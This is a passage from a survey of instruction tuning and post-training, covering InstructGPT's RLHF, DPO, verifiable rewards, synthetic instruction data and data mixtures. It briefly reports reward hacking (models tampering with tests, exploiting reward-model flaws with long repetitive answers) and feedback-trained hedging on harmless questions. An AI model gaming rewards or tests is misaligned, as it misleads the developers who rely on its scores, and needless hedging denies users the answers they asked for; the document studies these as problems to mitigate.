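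Model size also matters. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) retrained models on the same data with different parts of the definitions missing, always keeping two examples. Including the full definition instead of none raised the score of the 770-million-parameter T5 by 4.0 points and that of the 3-billion-parameter T5 by 9.4. The sentences explaining what each label means added only 0.7 points for the smaller model but 6.4 for the larger. Kung and Peng had removed this kind of sentence when testing the smaller model, where it matters less. Their test of the 7-billion-parameter Llama fits this account less well, because stripping the definitions lowered its score by only about three points.

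Even the larger T5 used definitions differently from how a person would. Descriptions of the input made little difference, and Yin and colleagues deleted about 60% of the words in the definitions without lowering the score. Definitions with shuffled words still gave about half the benefit of intact ones.

Such results count against the models only if people behave differently. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They gave people and models pairs of sentences suited to an inference question, but told them to do something else, such as judge whether the sentences meant the same thing. They chose pairs for which the two tasks had opposite answers. People mostly followed the instruction. T0++, a version of T0 with more training data, and Flan-T5 tended to answer the inference question anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people,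 though inconsistent. When the instruction was irrelevant, such as a remark about Middle English, both people and models answered the inference question, so good scores with a nonsensical prompt are not enough by themselves to conclude that a model fails to understand.

Tuned models of this generation did use information from instructions, but a familiar-looking input often overrode the instructions. Kung and Peng's more lasting point is that when a base model answers in the wrong format, a tuned model's gain over it may reflect very little instruction following.

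### Which kinds of variety help

There is a simple reason why variety should make a model use its instructions. If every training example has the same instruction, ignoring it costs nothing, because it never helps to predict the response. With a handful of instructions, the model can memorize what to do for each. Only when there are many does a general procedure for reading them become the easier way to lower the loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes the same shift in toy problems such as linear regression, where

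 this 2025 paper found that models moved from memorizing the training tasks to solving new ones as the number of tasks grew.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, measured about how many different instructions a model must be trained on before it can follow new ones. They trained tiny models to apply replacement rules to strings of letters. For example, given "mississippi" and the rule that "iss" becomes "art", the right output is "martissippi". The training set always had a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, however many examples of each rule they had, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded even with few examples of each.

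The rules also had to be of different kinds. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on 500 or fewer rules, all about highly repetitive strings, the models never learned to handle less repetitive strings, but mixing several kinds of pattern in training helped.

They found a similar but weaker effect in real models. A coding model tuned on 20,000 coding examples averaged 64.2 on programming tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 from 75,000 coding examples, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5. In a general-purpose model, replacing half of 20,000 math, coding and logic examples with broader instructions raised the overall average from 39.1 to 44.9. Most of that gain came from IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Without IFEval, the average rose only from 47.3 to 49.0. Variety seems to have improved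 instruction following far more than knowledge or reasoning.

Varying the wording of prompts helps even when the task stays the same. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on puzzles with one fixed prompt tended to memorize that prompt and fail when the rules changed. Training on varied prompts greatly improved results on unseen versions of the instructions, which supports Sanh and colleagues' emphasis on creative prompts.

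The evidence that the number of tasks matters on its own is weaker. In *Forge* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning on optimization problems, training on ten tasks gave a score of 53.6 on outside tests and training on three gave 53.0. That difference is small enough to be noise, although the paper presents task diversity as a striking driver of generalization. Similarity between the training tasks and the new task may matter more. According to *The Right Time Matters* (2024), carry-over appears early in instruction tuning and depends strongly on how closely the training examples resemble the test. A large collection may help partly because it is more likely to contain something close to the new task.

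That possibility is harder to rule out with recent datasets. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes using 4.3 million templates to turn pretraining documents into about 1.08 billion instructions, with no template supplying more than 0.09% of them. The number of templates in use grew roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so doubling it would take about 18 times as many documents. FLAN's method of holding out whole clusters worked because there were only 12, but with millions of templates it is difficult to tell which requests a model was never trained on.

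## What do human demonstrations and feedback add?

FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct were trained mostly on research tasks rewritten as instructions, whereas OpenAI built InstructGPT from its customers' requests. OpenAI paid people to write good responses (demonstrations) and to rank the model's own responses (feedback). Training on demonstrations alone made GPT-3 much better at answering requests. Adding feedback produced answers that people liked even more, though it lowered scores on some other tests.

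### What customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Most of the prompts used for feedback came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. Of these requests, 45.6% were for generated text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were for ideas and 8.4% were chat. The rest included requests to rewrite, summarize and classify text.

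Research datasets contain few requests like these, because researchers favor tasks that a program can grade. Classification and question answering are easy to grade this way, but they made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Generating text and brainstorming made up about 57%, and a request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal has no single correct answer for a program to check. Ouyang and colleagues add that research datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

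To see how much this mattered, they tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of a GPT-3 tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations. The FLAN version won 29.8% of the comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%. The demonstrations worked better than datasets about 70 times larger, but the test favored them because they resembled the requests, just as research tasks favored Tk-Instruct when it beat InstructGPT.

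### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI began with ordinary instruction tuning, on 12,725 prompts with written responses. Only 1,430 of the prompts came from customers, and labelers wrote the others. There were fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because OpenAI made several prompts from one instruction by changing the solved examples that accompanied it. The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts. The loss on held-out responses started to rise after one epoch, but OpenAI trained for 16 because longer training kept improving people's ratings of the model's responses.

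The next step was to train a reward model, which predicts how much labelers will like a response. For each of 33,207 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, most of them written by the supervised models. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse member. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

where x is the prompt and r is the score that the reward model gives a response. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the better response leads by one point, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the largest GPT-3, since bigger reward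 models were less stable to train.

Reinforcement learning then used 31,144 customer prompts with no human labels at all. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize was

r(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where y is the response, p is its probability under the model in training and p₀ its probability under the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that model. Without it, the language model could find strange responses that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a response that had become 100 times more likely than before lost about 0.09 points.

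In the final version, OpenAI combined reinforcement learning with continued training to predict ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues usually call this version "InstructGPT". Training the largest InstructGPT model took 1.6% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, and training on demonstrations alone took 0.13%.

### How much of the improvement came from feedback

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

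Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model had been trained on 13,000 demonstrations, but it had also gone through RLHF with pretraining text mixed in, so the result shouldn't be credited to the demonstrations alone, as it sometimes is. The small model was better at giving people the kind of answer they had asked for, but it wasn't more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 55% and GPT-3 scored 78%.

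The best measure of what feedback added is that InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. Some of this large gain may not come from ranking itself. Nearly nine-tenths of the demonstration prompts came from labelers, while most of the reward model's prompts, all of the reinforcement learning prompts and the test prompts came from customers. The later stages therefore used requests more like those in the test, and they also took far more human work. OpenAI did not report how well a model would have done if labelers had spent the same effort writing responses to customers' prompts.

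On other measures, demonstrations helped more than feedback did. In OpenAI's results for all model sizes combined, GPT-3's outputs suited a customer assistant 81.1% of the time, compared with 88.0% for models trained on demonstrations alone and 90.2% for InstructGPT. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain nothing absent from the source text, GPT-3 made things up 41.4% of the time, compared with 7.8% for models trained on demonstrations alone and 17.2% for InstructGPT. (Ouyang and colleagues' paper gives 21% for InstructGPT.) Demonstrations thus account for all of this improvement, and the later training on feedback seems to have undone part of it. One possible reason is that the demonstrations taught models to give very short answers, which leave less room for invention.

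Feedback raised automatic scores more than demonstrations did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest GPT-3 gave answers rated both true and informative 25% of the time, compared with 27% after training on demonstrations and 69% for InstructGPT, which was also trained with feedback. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scoring exaggerated the gains from feedback. When people judged the answers, the improvement was small but statistically significant.

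Feedback also led to some bad habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging because they had told labelers to reward humility.

### The alignment tax

OpenAI used the term "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses when developers train it to do what people want. The table shows zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD v2 and DROP both consist of questions about passages, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic.

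| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | With RLHF | With RLHF and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Demonstrations alone lowered all four scores. RLHF lowered them further, by 14 points on SQuAD v2. Mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the loss on every score except DROP. Raising β, the strength of the penalty for drifting, worked less well. Even at 100 times the usual β, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did not fully recover.

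Some of the tax may reflect the form of the answers rather than lost ability. The 12-point gap on DROP disappeared when the prompt included solved examples, where the model trained on demonstrations scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. But a gap of about five points remained on translation.

### Why feedback can improve on imitation

In supervised training, the model learns to predict each token from a correct beginning that someone else has written. In use, it predicts each token from its own earlier ones, so one early mistake can lead to a situation its training never covered. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens supervised fine-tuning to behavior cloning, in which a machine learns by copying an expert's actions. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own responses, so its actual mistakes can receive low scores.

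Training a model to imitate one correct wording also makes other correct wordings less likely, whereas a good reward model would score them all highly. And because a demonstration contains only a good answer, it doesn't show which of the model's other likely answers are bad.

Human feedback also helps because judging is often easier than writing. Many people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two is better. A model trained on sonnets they wrote would learn to imitate mediocre ones, but if they rank the model's own attempts, training can favor the best of these, including some that are better than anything the judges would have written. This advantage is weaker where judging is hard, since it can take an expert to notice the error in a long proof or in confident medical advice, and a labeler who misses the error will reward it.

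Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model actually produces, which is a good reason to train on demonstrations first. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 1% of the time and writes 16 responses to each question. On about 85% of questions, all 16 will be wrong, so there will be no correct response to reward. If demonstrations first raise the model's success rate to 10%, that share falls to about 19%.

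### Preferences without a reward model, and rewards without people

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same ranked pairs without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It compares how much more likely each response has become since training started, and lowers the loss

−log σ(β log[p(better) / p₀(better)] − β log[p(worse) / p₀(worse)])

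where all the probabilities are conditional on the prompt and p₀ belongs to the starting model. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. This has the same form as the reward model's loss, with the change in a response's probability serving as its score. DPO is simpler and cheaper than PPO because the model doesn't have to write anything during training. But the pairs are fixed in advance, so the model does not get feedback on whatever new mistakes it starts to make, and DPO loses part of the advantage that reinforcement learning has over imitation.

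Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still trains the model on its own responses, but a program scores them instead of a reward model. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on an open model with 209 billion parameters, describes typical rules. The program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, runs code against tests, and checks whether a response satisfies the constraints in an instruction. In a simple version of the update, the model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is compared with the average. If four are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25. The difference is then +0.75 for the correct responses and −0.25 for the others, and its sign and size determine how much training raises or lowers each response's probability. Programs are cheaper and more consistent than labelers, but a model can still cheat, for example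 by tampering with the tests. InfiX-V1's developers give a response zero reward when they find evidence of cheating. They still use a language model to judge writing and open-ended conversation.

### A pipeline from 2026

Developers now combine these stages into long sequences. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned GLM-4.5-Air-Base into an assistant. This open model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for any one token. The team first ran SFT on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, about 700 times as many as OpenAI's demonstrations. After masking, 27.0 billion tokens counted toward the loss. Scores on outside tests leveled off within the first of three epochs, although the training loss kept falling, so the team took a checkpoint from about halfway through and trained it further with seven stages of reinforcement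 learning.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Change on a test it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Program checks the answer | GPQA, 68.2 to 73.5 |
| Coding | Program runs tests | LiveCodeBench, 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a language model | IFBench, 63.8 to 77.8 |
| General agent | Program checks the final state of a database | Tau2-Retail, 74.0 to 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Program runs tests | SWE-bench Verified, 65.6 to 67.8 |
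| Search agent | Language model grades the answer | BrowseComp, 34.2 to 37.2 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard creative writing, 38.6 to 53.0 |

The agent stages train the model to complete tasks by using tools over many steps. Chang and colleagues put the rewards that are hardest to game first and the reward model last, so that the language model has less time to learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. They did not test other complete orders, and they describe theirs as one that worked rather than the best.

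The instruction-following stage shows how much has changed since InstructGPT. It used 14,000 single requests, each with two to six constraints that a program could check, such as a limit on the length of every paragraph. Another 13,000 items were conversations in which a language model played the user and made requests intended to make the assistant fail, such as revisions to earlier requirements. The model being trained received a reward only if it met every condition. This raised its score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 90.5 to 94.5, and on IFBench, which uses less familiar constraints, from 63.8 to 77.8. Its score on a test of long conversations rose from 31.1 to 55.8. When the team also gave credit for optional qualities, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers aimed at as many of those qualities as possible.

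The last stage is RLHF in a looser sense than OpenAI's, because the team collected no new human judgments and used an existing open reward model to score responses to 75,815 prompts. The model's creative writing improved greatly, but its final score of 53.0 was still below the 60.3 of GLM-4.5-Air, the finished assistant that the base model's developer released.

### Does supervised fine-tuning build ability?

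Chang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning builds broad abilities and that reinforcement learning mostly refines them. Before any reinforcement learning, their model beat the finished GLM-4.5-Air by 5 points on IFEval, 24 on IFBench and nearly 7 on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, but trailed it by almost 6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

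So a model can reach a high level without reinforcement learning of its own, at least when its data include worked answers from other capable models. But the comparison doesn't show how much ability SFT added, because it is with another finished model rather than the base model. The results of the coding stage fit the claim that reinforcement learning is better at refinement. The stage raised the share of problems solved on a single attempt by 7.3 points, but raised the share solved at least once in eight attempts by only 2.3 points. Most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve sometimes.

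Several researchers came to view SFT less favorably in 2025. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trace this view to Chu and colleagues, whose slogan was "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", and to later work on mathematical reasoning. They first reproduced the pattern of limited generalization. After one epoch of training on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from Alibaba, was much better at mathematics but gained little on some other kinds of reasoning and got worse at following instructions.

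Then they kept training, and over eight epochs scores outside mathematics often fell before rising above the base model's. By the end, GPQA had risen from 44.1 to 63.3, a programming test from 37.5 to 55.1 and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9, although every training problem was mathematical. Repeating a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. With the same number of updates, the model scored 61.7 on the 2024 AIME after seeing 2,500 examples eight times, compared with 48.0 after seeing 20,000 once.

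This result counters the strong claim that SFT only memorizes, but it doesn't establish that SFT generalizes as well as reinforcement learning. It also depended on good data and a capable base model. Training the same model on a dataset with poorer solutions lowered its programming score from 37.5 to 20.4 and its IFEval score to 52.8. A different base model, InternLM2.5-20B, did worse on IFEval even after training on the good data. A base model that already scores 64.2 on IFEval has probably seen many instructions in pretraining, so these gains may be weak evidence about a base model like GPT-3.

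### Which method forgets less?

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger on keeping old abilities than on learning new ones. *TMS* (2026) cites several studies that found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning caused a negligible loss of instruction following, as measured by IFEval, in a family of models that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

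A likely reason is that reinforcement learning selects among responses the model already tends to give. SFT can train the model on text it would almost never write, and making that text likely may take larger changes to the parameters. If so, the source of the training text matters more than whether there is a reward. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method that supports this. One copy of the model is given a demonstration and guides a second copy that is not, using text the second copy wrote. The method reduced forgetting without an explicit reward. InfiX-V1's developers use a related technique to combine more than ten specialist models into one. The combined model writes a continuation, and the relevant specialist's probabilities for each next token serve as the target.

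Changes to SFT can also reduce forgetting. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports that giving some tokens more weight in the loss than others better balances learning and forgetting.

Reinforcement learning can also harm a model's existing abilities, however. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes evidence that it can narrow the range of things a model does. In OpenAI's experiments, RLHF without pretraining text damaged reading and translation much more than demonstrations had. Amazon's team saw similar losses in its final stage. One set of prompts hurt coding and instruction following until the team removed the faulty examples. Another set, which the reward model could not score consistently, hurt scientific reasoning. The earlier stages, most of which used programs to check the answers, caused little measurable loss. The advantage that recent studies find may therefore depend on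 a reliable reward, which is missing for many of the customer requests OpenAI wanted to serve, such as stories and advertisements.

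## Where do the instructions and responses come from?

People wrote the responses in OpenAI's first instruction data. In today's open training recipes, language models write most of the responses and many of the instructions. Instruction-response pairs are now cheap enough to use by the million, so developers put much of their effort into choosing which to keep.

### Pairs that people write

In 2023 the software company Databricks had its employees write about 15,000 pairs of instructions and responses for a dataset called Dolly, and volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant. No Robots, a set of 9,500 prompts, came from expert annotators, according to *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open post-training recipe.

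Human-written datasets are small because the work is slow. The writer has to think of a task and know enough to do it well. The tasks also lack variety, since people mostly propose ones that are already popular in language research, according to *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). Large companies can pay for much more. Meta's researchers Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) report in *ALMA* that the company used millions of human annotations for Llama 3 Instruct, although that figure includes ratings of responses as well as written responses.

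Annotators' working conditions vary a lot. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey said their pay was fair. But Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing firm Sama took home less than $2 an hour for labeling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Their labels were used to build a filter for toxic text, not to create instruction–response pairs, so the report offers little evidence of what people earn for writing demonstrations.

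### Logs of real conversations

Some instructions come from chatbot logs, which record what people ask for. ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. WildChat's creators offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded. Lambert and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from WildChat for Tülu 3 but left out ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to let their conversations be used for training.

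Real requests are messy, however. *Olmo 3* describes removing or thinning out WildChat prompts that do not suit a text model, such as requests for images, and excess simple greetings. The logged answers also include the mistakes of whatever model the person was using, so developers often keep only the prompts and have a newer model answer them.

### The Self-Instruct algorithm

Wang and colleagues wanted a base model to write its own training data. They ran the following algorithm on the largest GPT-3 model.

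1. Wang and colleagues, with their labmates, wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one solved example. These tasks form the initial pool.
2. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from earlier rounds of generation, and puts them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
3. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task or not, guided by 31 labeled examples in the prompt.
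4. GPT-3 writes examples for each instruction. It normally writes an input and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit, because otherwise the inputs mostly fell under one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences.
5. The program filters the results. An instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7. The program also drops instructions that mention images or graphs, examples that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that merely repeat the input.
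6. The program returns to step 2.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The outputs were short, averaging 19 words. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable.

The data worked well anyway. Given only task definitions, the untuned GPT-3 scored 6.8 on the 119 held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. After tuning on its own output it scored 39.9, almost level with the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT trained on human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct. The low starting score supports this explanation, since the untuned GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. Wrong answers in the right format can correct those faults, but they are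 much less suitable for teaching a model mathematics or medicine.

### What Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and Magpie changed

Stanford's Alpaca (2023) generated its pairs with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, instead of a base model. The team used a longer prompt with more detailed directions for writing instructions, and *REFINE-AF* (2025) reused that prompt. They also asked for 20 instructions at a time and dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks. Generating the 52,000 pairs cost less than $500.

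In Evol-Instruct (2023), a model makes an existing instruction harder by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, or it writes a new instruction on a rarer topic. "Name the capital of France" might become "List every seat of the French government since 1789, with dates, in a table". The method is still in use, and *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes turning simple instructions into difficult ones by adding complex constraints. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) argues that small models do this rewriting better than large ones.

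Magpie (2024) eliminated the seed tasks. It gives a tuned model a chat template that ends just after the marker for the start of the user's turn. The most likely continuation is a user's request, so the model writes one. Magpie then puts that request into the template as usual and collects the model's answer.

Magpie's data seem to be the best for training models in conversation. In Lambert and colleagues' comparison of models with about 8 billion parameters, one built on Magpie data had the best score on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the test in which a model judges answers, with 49.0 against 34.5 for the finished Tülu 3. But it scored only 38.8 on IFEval, against 82.4 for Tülu 3, and 5.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 43.7. Some of the lowest scores reflect answers in the wrong format, so the gap in ability is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

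### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

These methods are now parts of larger pipelines. The supervised data for the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* Think contain 2.27 million prompts. About 4% of them come from WildChat and 0.3% from OpenAssistant. Most of the rest are mathematics, science and programming problems, many of which appear several times with different solutions. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the responses. For one set of programming problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions per problem, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

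NVIDIA uses a different teacher model for each skill in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it wrote the mathematical solutions, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the competitive programming solutions. For chat, NVIDIA started with real prompts from WildChat and LMArena, a site where people compare models. GLM-5 wrote several replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. GLM-5 also wrote the user's follow-up messages, using handwritten strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. Some earlier assistant replies in these conversations are deliberately mediocre, but only the last reply counts toward the loss, so the model practices giving a good answer after a poor one without learning to write poor answers.

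Older mixtures are also still in use. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model that a small team trained for about $5,000 and tuned on the English part of the Tülu 3 data from 2024.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

Developers start by removing duplicates. Self-Instruct's overlap rule is one way to do this, but it compares only wording, so two differently worded versions of the same request can both get through.

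They then check quality, using the same kinds of programs and scoring models that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. When the data record an agent's work over many steps, they need to check the steps as well as the final result. NVIDIA discarded records in which a coding agent changed a program but never ran its tests, or kept undoing its own edits, because a model trained on them would learn those habits even if the task had succeeded.

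Synthetic data also tend to lack variety. Yasunaga and colleagues used a Self-Instruct-style method to get 100 million prompts from a Llama 3 base model. They found too many ordinary requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, and too few detailed ones, such as a medical question with symptoms and lab results. They sorted the prompts into a million clusters by similarity, then for each round of training chose 50,000 clusters and took one prompt from each, so common types of request got no extra weight. With this and other changes, their model, which started from only 9,000 labeled examples, scored 8.22 on a set of chat tests, against 8.25 for Meta's Llama 3 Instruct.

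Finally, developers remove test questions from the training data, since a model trained on a benchmark will score too well on it. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training prompt. They chose this simple method because comparing meanings flagged too many prompts that were merely on the same subject. It can still catch a mathematics problem that differs from a test question only in its numbers. In one public mathematics dataset, they removed 11.3% of the examples. Removing leaked questions slightly lowered the model's scores, as expected if some of the earlier success came from memory.

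### Building the Tülu 3 mixture

Lambert and colleagues began by tuning Llama 3.1 on their previous data mixture, Tülu 2, to see which skills lagged behind the best models. For each weak skill, they gathered data and trained a specialist model, ignoring its scores on other tests, to estimate how high the score for that skill could go. They then combined the specialists' data and kept adding, removing and shrinking datasets to bring the general model close to those estimates.

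Where public data fell short, GPT-4o wrote prompts from the viewpoint of about 250,000 short character descriptions, or personas, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. Asking a model for a coding problem thousands of times yields many similar problems, but changing the persona each time makes them more varied.

The final mixture has 939,344 prompts. Mathematics makes up 36% of them, coding 15%, general conversation 12%, safety 12%, knowledge 11%, languages other than English 11%, and precise instructions 3%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture had an average score of 60.1, compared with 48.3 for Tülu 2. Lambert and colleagues then retrained the model several times, leaving out a different group of data each time. In the table, GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

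| Supervised data | Average | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without math data | 58.2 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Most groups improved the skill they were meant for and did little for the others. These effects are unlikely to be noise, because five runs that differed only in their random seed had averages between 59.8 and 60.1. But the persona data deserve less credit than the table suggests. Their precise instructions cover the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so part of the 19-point gain comes from practice for the test. Lambert and colleagues also write that removing the persona data hurt GSM8K, but the score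 rose slightly in their own results.

Data that improves one skill can also weaken another. *Olmo 3* reports tests that added one dataset at a time to 100,000 reasoning examples. Adding precise instructions written with personas raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0.

A recent experiment suggests that developers should distrust small differences between training mixtures. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 base models on competition mathematics in 761 runs. They kept the amount of data fixed and varied the order of the skills, whether to mix them or teach them in blocks, and which skills to include. On average, each choice moved the score by one to two points, about as much as chance did. The largest effect of order was 6.2 points, but two repeats of the same comparison gave 1.0 and −1.5. Doubling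 the data, by contrast, reliably added about 4.6 points.

Comparing more recipes makes the problem worse. Suppose several recipes are equally good and a developer runs each once. With six recipes, the best score will exceed the worst by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise on average, and with 100 recipes by about 5. Chen and colleagues studied only mathematics, so their result does not cast doubt on the large effects of adding or removing a whole skill, as in Tülu 3. But if two mixtures differ by only a single point, a developer should repeat both runs before choosing between them.

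### Licenses

Responses written by another company's model can come with legal conditions. OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, which is one reason Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research. Open models can carry conditions too. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes using an NVIDIA dataset written partly by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who releases a model trained on that dataset must follow requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licenses, even if they never used either model.

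Developers who check licenses may have to discard most of a dataset. NVIDIA took a public collection of more than 97,000 records of research agents at work and kept about 21,700 after removing those without clear permission for commercial use. Lambert and colleagues, who built Tülu 3, traced where the parts of each public dataset they considered came from, and rejected one because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT. Even a clear license may not settle whether OpenAI's competitors can use a dataset like Tülu 3, which contains many responses by GPT-4o.

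### Languages other than English

Most of this material is in English, and translation is the cheapest way to extend it to other languages. For its safety data, for example, NVIDIA began with about 45,000 English examples and translated them into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. Software then translated each result back into English and scored its similarity to the original. The team dropped examples that scored below 0.8, which removed 10–15% in each language. They also checked the best and worst translations by hand to confirm that the filter was catching real failures. The final set has the 45,000 English examples and about 15,000 in each other language.

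Translating an example back into its original language can expose lost or garbled meaning, but it will not detect stilted phrasing. Translation also leaves the subject matter unchanged, so an example about American law is still about American law in Japanese. Building data for a particular language takes more work than translating it. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) built such data for Portuguese in *Tucano 2 Cool* and released open datasets for instruction tuning and preference training.

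### Instruction data in pretraining

Some instruction data are made for pretraining, including the NVIDIA dataset used in EngGPT2. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on an Alibaba model small enough to run on a phone, describes rewriting the question–answer pairs, tables and lists in the model's pretraining text to make their content easier to learn. The model was still instruction-tuned afterwards, on 3 million pairs.

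The French company Pleias dropped the separate stage. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a set of almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic questions, answers and other tasks based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes about 100 questions for each passage, varying the difficulty, the language and the type of user. A second model writes the reasoning and the answer from the passage rather than from memory. For a fifth of the questions, the right response is a refusal, a correction or an expression of doubt. Without these examples, a model trained on SYNTH would learn to answer every question confidently.

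To test the data, Pleias trained three models of the same design, each with 600 million parameters. Two learned from ordinary documents, and neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers until Pleias tuned it on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Pretraining data | Separate tuning | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes | 26.1 | 10.2 |
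| Educational PDFs | Yes | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | No | 42.2 | 24.3 |

The ordinary models' multiple-choice scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. SYNTH's lead does not depend much on its written reasoning, since a model trained without that reasoning still scored 41.8 and 22.0.

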